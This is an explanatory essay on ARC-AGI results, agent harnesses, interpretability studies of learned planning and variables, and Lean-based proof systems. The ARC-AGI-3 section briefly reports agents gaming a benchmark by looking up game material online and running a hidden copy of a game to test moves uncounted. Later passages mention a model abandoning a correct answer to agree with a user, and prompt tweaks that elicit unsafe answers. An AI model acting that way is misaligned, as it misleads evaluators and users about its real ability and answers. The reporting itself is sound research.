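Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new task from a few examples. Each task has its own hidden rule, so memorising the rules of earlier tasks helps little. Researchers have tried symbolic programs with no neural network, neural networks that don't output an explicit rule, and many combinations of the two. The results are therefore unusually good evidence on whether symbolic reasoning is necessary.

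### One puzzle and its program

In the first two versions, each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting, and whether things are the same or different. Most people can solve most of the tasks, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

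Here is a made-up puzzle, smaller and easier than the real ones. A 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colours.

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
4 0 2     0 0 0     0 5 0     0 0 0     6 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0     1 0 0  →  0 5 0     6 0 8  →  ? ? ?
0 3 0     4 3 2     0 5 0     1 5 0     0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

One guess is that each column's colour moves to the bottom row and the rest of the column becomes empty. That fits the first example but not the second, where two cells of colour 5 end up on top of each other. The coloured cells are falling, and a short Python program can express this:

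```
def solve(grid):
    columns = zip(*grid)
    fallen = [sorted(column, key=bool) for column in columns]
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*fallen)]
```

The program takes each column, moves the empty cells to the top without changing the order of the coloured ones, and turns the columns back into rows. For the test grid, it outputs an empty top row, followed by the rows 6 0 0 and 6 0 8. It would work equally well on a grid a hundred times the size.

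A program that sorts each column by colour number, with the highest number at the bottom, also fits both examples. The two programs give the same output on this test grid, but if a column had colour 7 above colour 3, the sorting program would swap them and the falling program would not. The examples don't show which program is right. People choose falling because they have seen things fall, and a machine needs a similar preference, which a programmer can supply or training can produce.

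Systems that attempt these tasks mostly use one of four methods:

- A hand-built program search combines operations that its programmers supplied and tests the combinations on the examples.
- A network that adapts during the test adjusts its parameters to the examples and then outputs the answer grid. Nobody ever sees a rule.
- A language model writes programs like the one above, runs them on the examples and revises those that fail.
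- A language model reasons in words and outputs the grid directly.

Scores also depend on which set of tasks is used. Anyone can study the public evaluation tasks. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models, so they pass through the companies' servers. Scores on the private tasks decide the annual contest on the website Kaggle, where entries run offline. Despite its name, the contest's "public leaderboard" shows scores on hidden tasks, not the public evaluation tasks, while the contest is running.

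Contest entries also have far less computing power than commercial models. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists their budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the arrival of o3

During the 2024 contest, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%. ARC Prize (2024) was surprised that systems using large commercial models, with 1,000 times the computing budget, had made about the same progress. At that point, size alone did not seem to help much on these puzzles.

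Two weeks later, on 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason in writing before it answers. After this result, it was hard to argue that language models could not handle new puzzles at all.

Much smaller systems then reached scores that had recently won contests. The Tiny Recursive Model, described in one of the prizewinning papers that ARC Prize lists for 2025, has only about 7 million parameters. It revises its answer repeatedly without writing a program, and it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. SOAR, in which a language model writes programs and then trains on its own search records, scored up to 52%. So networks that wrote explicit programs still scored fairly close to those that didn't on this test. The next version was much harder for small networks, and the Tiny Recursive Model scored about 8% on it.

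### ARC-AGI-2: from 24% to 91% in a year

For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the designers removed puzzles that a brute-force search could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each task. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they also had two to ten people attempt each task, and every task proved solvable by people with no training. In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams competed, and the winner, a purely neural system called NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private tasks at about 20 cents per task.

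Outside the contest, systems achieved higher scores by spending more money. On the semi-private tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% at $77.16 per problem. The company Poetiq then reached 54% at $30.57 by putting existing language models inside its own software, as TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports. A month later, Poetiq used the newer GPT-5.2 to reach 75% for under $8 per task, though on the public tasks rather than the semi-private ones, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize (2025) identified the year's main development as "refinement loops", in which a system keeps improving a candidate answer or program in response to feedback.

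On 4 December 2026 the foundation released the results of that year's contest. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private tasks, and that three other teams also passed 85%. The winning systems are open source and run offline, so they had no access to the largest commercial models during the test. In one year, the winning score on the same kind of hidden task had risen from 24% to 91%.

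The table lists other systems' scores and what each one used. The scores come from different sets of tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System | Method | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC (2025 winner) | Neural network | 24.03% | Private |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Language model answering directly | 45% | Semi-private |
| Frieder's agents | Language model that writes and tests programs | 87.22% | Contest's public leaderboard |
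| Network with 76 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 35.69% | Contest's public leaderboard |
| AlexNot | Hand-built program search | 13.33% | Public evaluation |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | Program search and neural network | 31.53% | Contest's leaderboard |

### A small network and a program with no network

The network with 76 million parameters is tiny beside a language model, and it started from random parameters, so it had no earlier training on text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde explains how a network of this general kind can work. Vakde converts each pair of grids into a sequence of tokens and trains a small transformer to predict them. Training happens during the test, on about a thousand puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden. Each puzzle has its own list of adjustable numbers, which can record what is special about its rule, while the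 shared parameters hold what the puzzles have in common. Vakde's network trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card, and scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

The larger network solved 35.69% of a much harder set of puzzles without being trained on general text or searching for programs. That counts against the view that networks can only repeat what they have seen in huge quantities of data. But its score is still far below those of systems that use language models and explicit programs.

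AlexNot is close to the opposite extreme. Case and Danger left out neural networks entirely to see how well a purely symbolic system could do. Their system looks for the program that best compresses the examples, meaning the one with the lowest total penalty for length and errors. In the falling puzzle, a program that listed the correct output for each example would make no errors, but it would be about as long as the grids it reproduces, so the short rule has a lower total penalty. The list would also be useless on the test grid.

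AlexNot uses an evolutionary search for such programs, keeping promising candidates and trying variations of them. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search, much as the trained network does in the neurosymbolic systems that Knoop and Chollet proposed. AlexNot keeps several rival explanations and estimates how likely each is. People can read every step of its reasoning.

It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task at an estimated cost of $0.000035, less than 1/5,000 of the 2025 winner's cost. Case and Danger describe the score as on a par with the top three of 2025, but those teams were scored on private tasks that nobody could study beforehand. Combining it with NVARC gave a fairer comparison, scoring 31.53% on hidden tasks against NVARC's 24.03%. Part of that lead may come from a difference between the leaderboard's tasks and the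 private ones, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

AlexNot shows that symbolic search can learn some new rules with very little computation and no training. It also shows the weakness of the hand-built approach, since it solved fewer than one in seven of the public tasks. Case and Danger do not want AI research to return to purely symbolic systems. They used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help with the code and the research, so a neural network helped build the system even though the finished version does not contain one.

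### How a top contest agent works

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that combines the two approaches. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. For each ARC-AGI-2 task, several agents separately write and test programs that might turn the input grids into the output grids. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers.

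Much of the work went into making the model small enough to run on the contest's hardware. The model's 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes when stored at 16 bits each. Frieder removed some parts of the network, stored others at three bits per parameter and retrained the smaller network to behave like the original. The system could then run on four modest graphics processors for twelve hours, and it scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard.

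Frieder attributes this result to many complementary choices in design and training, not to any single component. That makes it hard to credit the result to symbolic reasoning alone. The system relies on explicit programs and an interpreter, but it would also fail without the trained network that proposes the programs. Testing a version that kept the network but removed the interpreter would show how much running the programs adds.

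### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The earlier tests gave the player all the examples, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to choose actions that reveal the rules.

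The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. To score 100%, a system must complete every level in no more actions than the baseline. A system that experiments at random therefore scores badly even if it eventually wins.

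The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. Models often mistook the games for familiar ones. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a language model might decide it was playing Battleships or Pac-Man and be unable to drop the idea. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the models' recorded reasoning with a correct strategy for each game. The models sometimes noticed what a single action did without working out the general rule, or completed an early level and learned nothing that helped with the next one.

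Progress was slow and then very fast. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the best verified score on 30 June 2026 was still 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% on the semi-private games. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on them under the same standard conditions, and 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the software around it.

### Why the harness matters so much

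ARC Prize runs its official comparisons in a standard harness. Between requests, the model keeps only what it chose to write in its notes, so it loses the rest of its reasoning every few moves. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it gets too long.

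OpenAI had argued for this change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. In December the foundation reported both kinds of score for newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
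|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%, Faisal reports.

The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so most of the difference seems to come from memory. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness but 96.7% with the adapter. Keeping earlier work helped far more than extra reasoning before each move. Runs with the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens across the games that both harnesses solved.

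People can reasonably disagree about which score is right. Kamradt argues that the harness should be plain because clever software would hide what the model itself lacks, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to succeed in the standard conditions. But nobody counts it as help when people keep their memories between moves. Neither harness supplied a program search or a model of the game, which is the important fact for whether AGI needs symbolic reasoning.

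Harnesses that do supply more can raise weaker models' scores substantially. NVIDIA says its agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Results like this don't show which feature of the software was responsible, because such systems usually change the model's memory, tools and instructions together.

### The notation that Astra invented

GPT-6 Astra's notes in the standard harness look a little like code. ARC Prize found that the model had developed a compact shorthand for each game, covering the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the moving parts of colours 8 and 10. Another note recorded that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Astra also wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules. ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other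 models, but Astra's notes were more precise and denser.

In this shorthand, a small set of signs can be recombined to describe any position or plan in the game, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind needed. Nobody at ARC Prize told the model to write like this, but the harness encouraged it, because anything the model left out of its notes was lost and exact notation stores a lot in a small space. The model had also learned from text full of code and algebra.

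ARC Prize separately tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which gave it a protected area for running its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and finally one to compare its predictions with what it saw.

With the provider adapter and no such area for running code, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This result contradicted ARC Prize's prediction before the launch that efficiency would continue to separate people from AI. However, the action count excludes what a model learned beforehand, which would count against the model under Chollet's own measure of intelligence.

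### Making a model write the game as a program

Schema, a harness from the company Impossible Research, requires a model to do what Astra did without being told to. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare this method to the way a physicist works. The model first decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes the objects, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and plans its moves by running the program instead of using up real actions.

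Schema scored 98.98% on the 25 public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on the same games in the standard harness. Explicit programs may not account for all of the improvement, because Schema also gave the model a lasting record of the game, which the standard harness did not. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues also ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

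To isolate the effect of programs, researchers have to vary that requirement alone. Sergey Rodionov of SingularityNET built an agent like Schema and described it in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026). With GPT-5.5, it scored 58.12% on the public games. While testing early versions, he found that agents sometimes cheated. One apparently looked up material about its game on the web, and another seems to have started a second copy of a game to try out moves without having them counted. He blocked both methods and discarded the affected results.

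Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, then took the agent apart. He compared four versions:

- The text version keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The program version must also maintain a program that simulates the game.
- The simplification version receives repeated instructions to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
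- The verification version must also make its program reproduce every past observation exactly, and gets tools for checking this.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

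Requiring a program raised the score in one of the four settings and lowered it, slightly or clearly, in the other three. A program helped mainly when the agent also had to check it. Using a stronger model with more reasoning usually made a bigger difference than the choice of version. The four versions averaged 34% in the weakest setting and 73% in the strongest.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the gap nearly closed. The text version completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline and scored 95.97%. The verification version scored 98.77% but used more than three times as many tokens, by Rodionov's weighted count.

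These were all public games, so the newer models might have been trained on them. Each version played each game only once, so luck matters a good deal. In one game, the verification version scored 4.76% with the strongest of the settings in the table but between 48% and 100% with the other three. The more serious limit for the debate about symbols is that even the text version could write and run Python at any time. Rodionov showed that the agent does not need to maintain a full simulation of the game, but he did not test whether it could succeed without code.

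PRO-LONG supports the same conclusion. It keeps the history in a log and retrieves the relevant parts, without requiring a program of the game. Strands Agents' developers, who built a harness on the same research, say this approach matched Schema's scores while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than specialised harnesses.

### Two readings of the results

The ARC-AGI results can be read as showing that symbols are necessary, but they do not separate the effect of symbols from the effects of size, training and a year of general progress. The contest agents that Frieder describes write programs, as does Schema, and the model that first beat ARC-AGI-3 wrote its rules in a notation of its own. The networks known to work without explicit programs rank much lower on ARC-AGI-2. But the one with 76 million parameters has never read any text and is more than 2,000 times smaller than Frieder's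 language model was before compression, while NVARC and Gemini 3 Deep Think date from a year earlier.

The other reading is that trained networks began using symbols without anyone building in a symbolic component. LeCun and Browning expected this when they argued that machines could learn to manipulate symbols from experience. The reading fits Astra much better than it fits Schema, which instructs the model to write programs. It counts strongly against the claim that designers must build in symbolic reasoning, since Astra reached 99.9% in a harness with no program search or code interpreter.

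There is some support for the weaker claim that symbolic reasoning must arise somewhere in a general system. A network that is free to write anything and writes algebra evidently benefits from it, but may not need it. One test would be to restrict the same model's notes to ordinary prose, with no code or shorthand, and measure how far its score fell. This would not restrict the model's hidden reasoning, which could contain the same kind of notation and which outsiders cannot see.

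The tests provide much less evidence about self-play. AlexNot has no training, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 have no opposing player. Frieder used reinforcement learning on recordings of the agents' own attempts, but without an opponent or tasks that the model set for itself. OpenAI has not described Astra's training in enough detail to rule out either.

### Chollet's position and ARC-AGI-4

In 2024, Chollet and Knoop predicted that successful systems would combine a neural network's intuition with explicit programs, as the contest agents do. They also thought that language models could not adapt to even slight novelty, but a language model has now learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the typical person.

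ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra highlights the model's "compact symbolic world models" and describes its performance as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not call the model AGI. Chollet was an early reviewer of the analysis, though he may not agree with all of it. The games are small and involve no chance, and each has a fixed goal, whereas the real world is messier and often leaves the goal open. The foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

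ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. ARC Prize has also been considering how to test whether systems can improve themselves. In every test so far, a person wrote the rule and the solver had to find it. A good test of invention would be more relevant to the main argument for self-play, which is that it lets systems go beyond what people already know. It would also be harder to mark, because nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

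## What trained networks do internally

Anyone can read the shorthand that GPT-6 Astra wrote in its notes. A network might also carry out a search or manipulate symbols in its activations, the numbers its layers compute for a particular input. Nobody designs those computations, so researchers have to work them out by experiment. Testing Newell and Simon's hypothesis requires this kind of evidence.

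### Reading the activity, then changing it

Researchers usually start by looking for a quantity in the activations, such as where a chess network's move after next will land. They record the activations for thousands of inputs and train a probe, a very simple model, to predict the quantity from the activations.

An accurate probe is weak evidence that the network uses the quantity. The probe may have learned to compute the quantity itself, so researchers also train probes on the activations of a network with random parameters, or on the raw input, and compare the results. Even if the network encodes the quantity, it may not affect the output. For example, a network that counts chairs in photographs of kitchens may encode the time shown on a wall clock, although the time does not affect the count.

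The second step is therefore to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Almost any damage makes a network worse, so a change is convincing evidence only if it produces one specific behaviour or harms performance much more than a similar change elsewhere in the network.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a policy network from Leela Chess Zero, run without its tree search. The network is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker version could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network is given only the starting position.

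For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that mattered a lot to the solution. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the changed position into the network as it processed the original. The square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) turned out to be unusually important. Disturbing it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an average of 1.88. That is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to

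1/(1 + e^1.88) ≈ 13%

Excluding the first move's landing square and the square with the altered piece, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

They also found that one attention head often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one square, or one word, to another. This head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible connections between squares, and cutting the one between those two landing squares usually did far more harm than cutting the other 4,095 together. A probe correctly predicted where the third move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters. The opponent's reply, the second move, had no comparable effect, perhaps because it was obvious in most of these puzzles.

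*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of the fifth move and, much more faintly, the seventh. In puzzles with two about equally good first moves, disturbing the square where one of them would land made the network favour the other, and disturbing the third move of one line often did the same. The network was evidently comparing lines of play, which is closer to search than following a single line. But the effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Leela network runs the computations for different candidate moves largely in parallel, whereas a conventional search program examines positions one after another.

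A chess network can therefore look ahead without a search tree. But these results don't show that a network would develop this ability unaided, because Leela's network learned to match the results of tree searches by an earlier version.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a better test of that. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a search program, a supplied model of the game or an opponent.

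Their probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent replaced some that turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

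To test whether the agent followed these routes, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way to the goal. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short way and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long way. The agent then took the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns. Redirecting a box worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% with random patterns. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) objects that most of these levels were too simple to need long-term planning.

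*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) answered much of this doubt by showing how an agent of the same design builds its plans. Some groups of activations each represent a direction, and strong activity on a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network's learned connections extend a route by a square or so at a time. An obstacle produces negative activity, which travels back along the route and erases it, so another route can replace it.

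Erasing the stored activity in the 59 groups that held routes lowered the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 groups. The researchers found the same mechanism in four more networks trained from different random starting points. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers strengthened the connections that extend routes.

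The same study shows that reading a network's activity without also changing it can mislead. Using a probe to redirect the agent's own movements worked 21% of the time, while changing the groups the researchers had identified worked 53% of the time. The probe had also relied on activity that only tended to accompany the plan.

A network can learn to plan without self-play or built-in search, at least in a game whose grid matches the layout of the network. Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

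### Variables inside a language model

For symbols, the closest equivalent comes from a test much like the one that Marcus's group gave to infants. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama-3 70B two examples of a pattern made of random words, then the start of a third. After "lamp fog lamp" and "tin oak tin", for instance, "rug sky" should continue with "rug". The model was right 95% of the time. The researchers traced its answers to three groups of attention heads:

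1. In early layers, heads compare the words within each example and turn them into variables. The last "lamp" matches the first word, so it becomes an A, as any other word in its place would.
2. In middle layers, heads find the pattern in the variables, ABA, and predict that the next one is A.
3. In later layers, heads look up which word is A in the unfinished example and supply "rug".

To check the first stage, the researchers paired prompts in which the same word ended an example but played a different role, such as "lamp fog lamp" and "fog lamp lamp". Copying the early heads' output from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the other rule's answer. Switching off the most important heads of any stage quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas the researchers had to switch off almost all of the least important ones to have the same effect. The heads'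 output still carried traces of the particular words, so the variables were not perfectly abstract.

One simple task in one model is a narrow basis for a general claim. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for symbolic structure in seven language models. They started from the problem that adding up the activations for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same total as for "dogs chase cats". Attaching each word to a role solves this. Suppose that "cats" is 3 and "dogs" is 5, and that subjects go in the first place of a list and objects in the second. "Cats chase dogs" is then (3, 0) + (0, 5) = (3, 5), and "dogs chase cats" is (5, 3). The general formula is

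W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

where f stands for a word, r for its role, ⊗ for the operation that binds them together, and W and b for a fixed transformation of the total.

When the researchers replaced a network's own activations with the output of this formula, its behaviour hardly changed. When they moved "clever" from one role to another inside a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A formula fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject still worked on them. This is close to the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought such networks could not guarantee. However, these results mainly concern how networks store structured information, and a network could store it this way without processing it by general rules.

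*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reports the latest attempt to reproduce the three stages, using small networks trained from scratch on the same kind of pattern. Only the first stage appeared. In place of the other two, the networks applied the rule by gradually rotating their activations until the right word was in position to become the output. This shows that the last two stages are not the only way to do the task, but it doesn't refute the account of Llama, a far larger model with far more varied training.

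Li and Webb also measured how often swapping the variable inside a network changed its answer to the one given by the other rule. The rate was almost zero after training on 200 different prompts and 100% after training on 100,000 or more. It also reached 100% in a plain network with no attention heads, so the variety of the training data mattered much more than the network's design.

### The evidence for shortcuts

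Networks trained on less varied data learned shortcuts. In another of Li and Webb's experiments, each word always played the same role in training, so a network could memorise the roles and ignore the relations between words. These networks were almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but swapping the variable had almost no effect on them. When the researchers reversed the words' roles, networks with a vocabulary of only 100 words failed, but those with a much larger vocabulary did not.

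Large models may also rely on bundles of shortcuts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites a finding by Nikankin and colleagues that networks can do arithmetic with many rules of thumb instead of one general method. For example, one rule might put the sum of any two numbers in the thirties between 60 and 78, and another might make the sum end in 9 if the numbers end in 4 and 5. Together they give 34 + 35 = 69 without adding column by column. Such a model can be right very often and still fail on numbers its rules don't cover.

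A general method and a habit can also compete inside one network. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Jenner's chess network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the network found the solution, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but switched to another move in the final layers. When they repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as before, but they found a growing preference for safe moves. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the solutions the network abandoned involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it kept. Reducing the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats recovered 72% of the abandoned solutions in a separate set. The newer network that Lin and colleagues studied has a similar weakness. In one position, it gave a checkmate in one move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%.

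Superficial changes to a prompt can affect a language model's response when they shouldn't. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that unusual capitals, misspellings or a different tone can get a model to answer a dangerous request unsafely. Models also judge an argument's logic partly by whether its content is believable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the traces of particular words in Llama's variables might explain this.

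Those findings come from older models, and it is unclear how much they apply to the leading models of late 2026. Some related failures lasted into 2026. In March, the best models still mistook the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 for ones they knew, although GPT-6 Astra had largely overcome this by September. Sandmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which a language model had the correct answer in its middle layers but then dropped it to agree with the user.

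### Symbols as a function and as a design

Griffiths and colleagues think symbols may be better at describing the problems that minds and networks solve than at describing how they solve them. Language, logic and code follow symbolic rules, so a network trained on them will come to behave roughly as the rules require, much as a planet follows Newton's equations without containing them. McCoy and Webb co-authored this paper and also worked on the studies of symbolic structure above, so the two views are fairly close. The interventions count against the purely descriptive view. Changing one variable inside Llama changed its answer as a rule over variables predicts, which would be unlikely if nothing in the network functioned as a variable.

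If these mechanisms are real, designers don't need to build symbols in, at least for simple patterns. The mechanisms also give some support to the claim that symbols must arise somewhere. Yang and colleagues draw both conclusions, and see their results as partly vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn. The best evidence that symbols must arise is that small networks without the mechanism failed once the words changed roles. But results from a few toy networks cannot rule out that another mechanism would have worked, and nobody has examined a generally intelligent machine to see what it uses.

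The strength of the support also depends on how strictly we define symbolic reasoning. If the rules must apply regardless of content, Llama's variables don't qualify. Human reasoning wouldn't either, since people are also more likely to accept a bad argument when they believe its conclusion. A standard that excludes human reasoning can't be a requirement for general intelligence, so the claim worth testing is that a general system needs at least approximate symbols.

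## Frontier models at work: mathematics, formal proof and code

Some AI systems write mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer checks, while others write them in ordinary language, without an explicit symbolic system. Both kinds have attempted the same problems, so they can be compared directly.

A symbolic system can help find the idea for a proof, check the finished argument, or supply rewards while a model trains. News reports often blur these roles. A proof reported as "in Lean", for example, may be one that a model found in English and then translated into Lean.

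### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. It dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), and is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians, as Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, notes. This short proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

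```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨x, hx⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨x + y, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement. Lean's library, Mathlib, defines an even number as one that equals some number added to itself, so the next two lines name the halves of a and b, with a = x + x and b = y + y. The last line gives x + y as half of a + b, and omega, a small arithmetic solver, does the algebra. If the last line gave x instead, Lean would reject the proof. The kernel, a small program, does the final check and accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems.

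Lean finds very little by itself. Solvers such as omega handle routine steps, but a person or a model has to supply the idea.

Lean also doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the false statement as well-formed, but it wouldn't accept any proof of it.

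### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic engine. The engine applies geometric rules to the facts in a problem until it reaches the conclusion or can deduce nothing more. If it hasn't reached the conclusion, the language model adds a point or a line to the diagram and the engine tries again. For example, to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then deduce that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

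DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and it solved 25. Its symbolic engine alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written heuristics for what to add to the diagram. GPT-4, a general language model of the time, solved none when it had to write whole solutions in English. At the time, these results made it reasonable to think that a network needed a symbolic engine to do Olympiad geometry.

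The engine also supplied the training data by working out the consequences of random diagrams, which gave the language model 100 million examples without any human proofs. This isn't self-play even in the broad sense, because the model neither generated the diagrams nor played against an opponent.

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's training loop to Lean, with proof steps in place of game moves. Lean determines which steps are valid and when the proof is complete. To create practice problems, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million questions from ordinary language into Lean. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could try to disprove a statement as well as prove it, so even a bad translation was usable for practice.

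At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and trained on them, which is self-play in the broad sense. Lean was part of the search, checked the result and supplied the reward.

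### Gold medals in ordinary language

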